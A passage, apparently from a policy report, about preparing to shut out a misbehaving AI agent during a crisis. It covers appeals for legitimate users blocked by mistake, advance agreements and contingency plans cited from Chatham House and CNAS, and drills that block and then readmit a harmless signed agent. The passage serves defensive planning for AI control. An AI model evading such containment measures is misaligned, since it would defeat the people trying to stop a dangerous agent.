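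People and firms refused by mistake also need a quick way to regain access. The Conficker group closed a small number of legitimate websites and returned them soon after their owners complained, which it could do because the mistakes were few. A service that refused thousands of customers would need extra staff to handle appeals, and an order could require it to arrange for those staff in advance.

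Much of this work has to happen before an emergency. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends drafting agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly in an AI crisis. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, calls for contingency plans and closer links between the agencies and companies that would respond. Services could test such a plan by measuring how long it takes them all to shut out a harmless agent that signs its requests, and then to let it back in.
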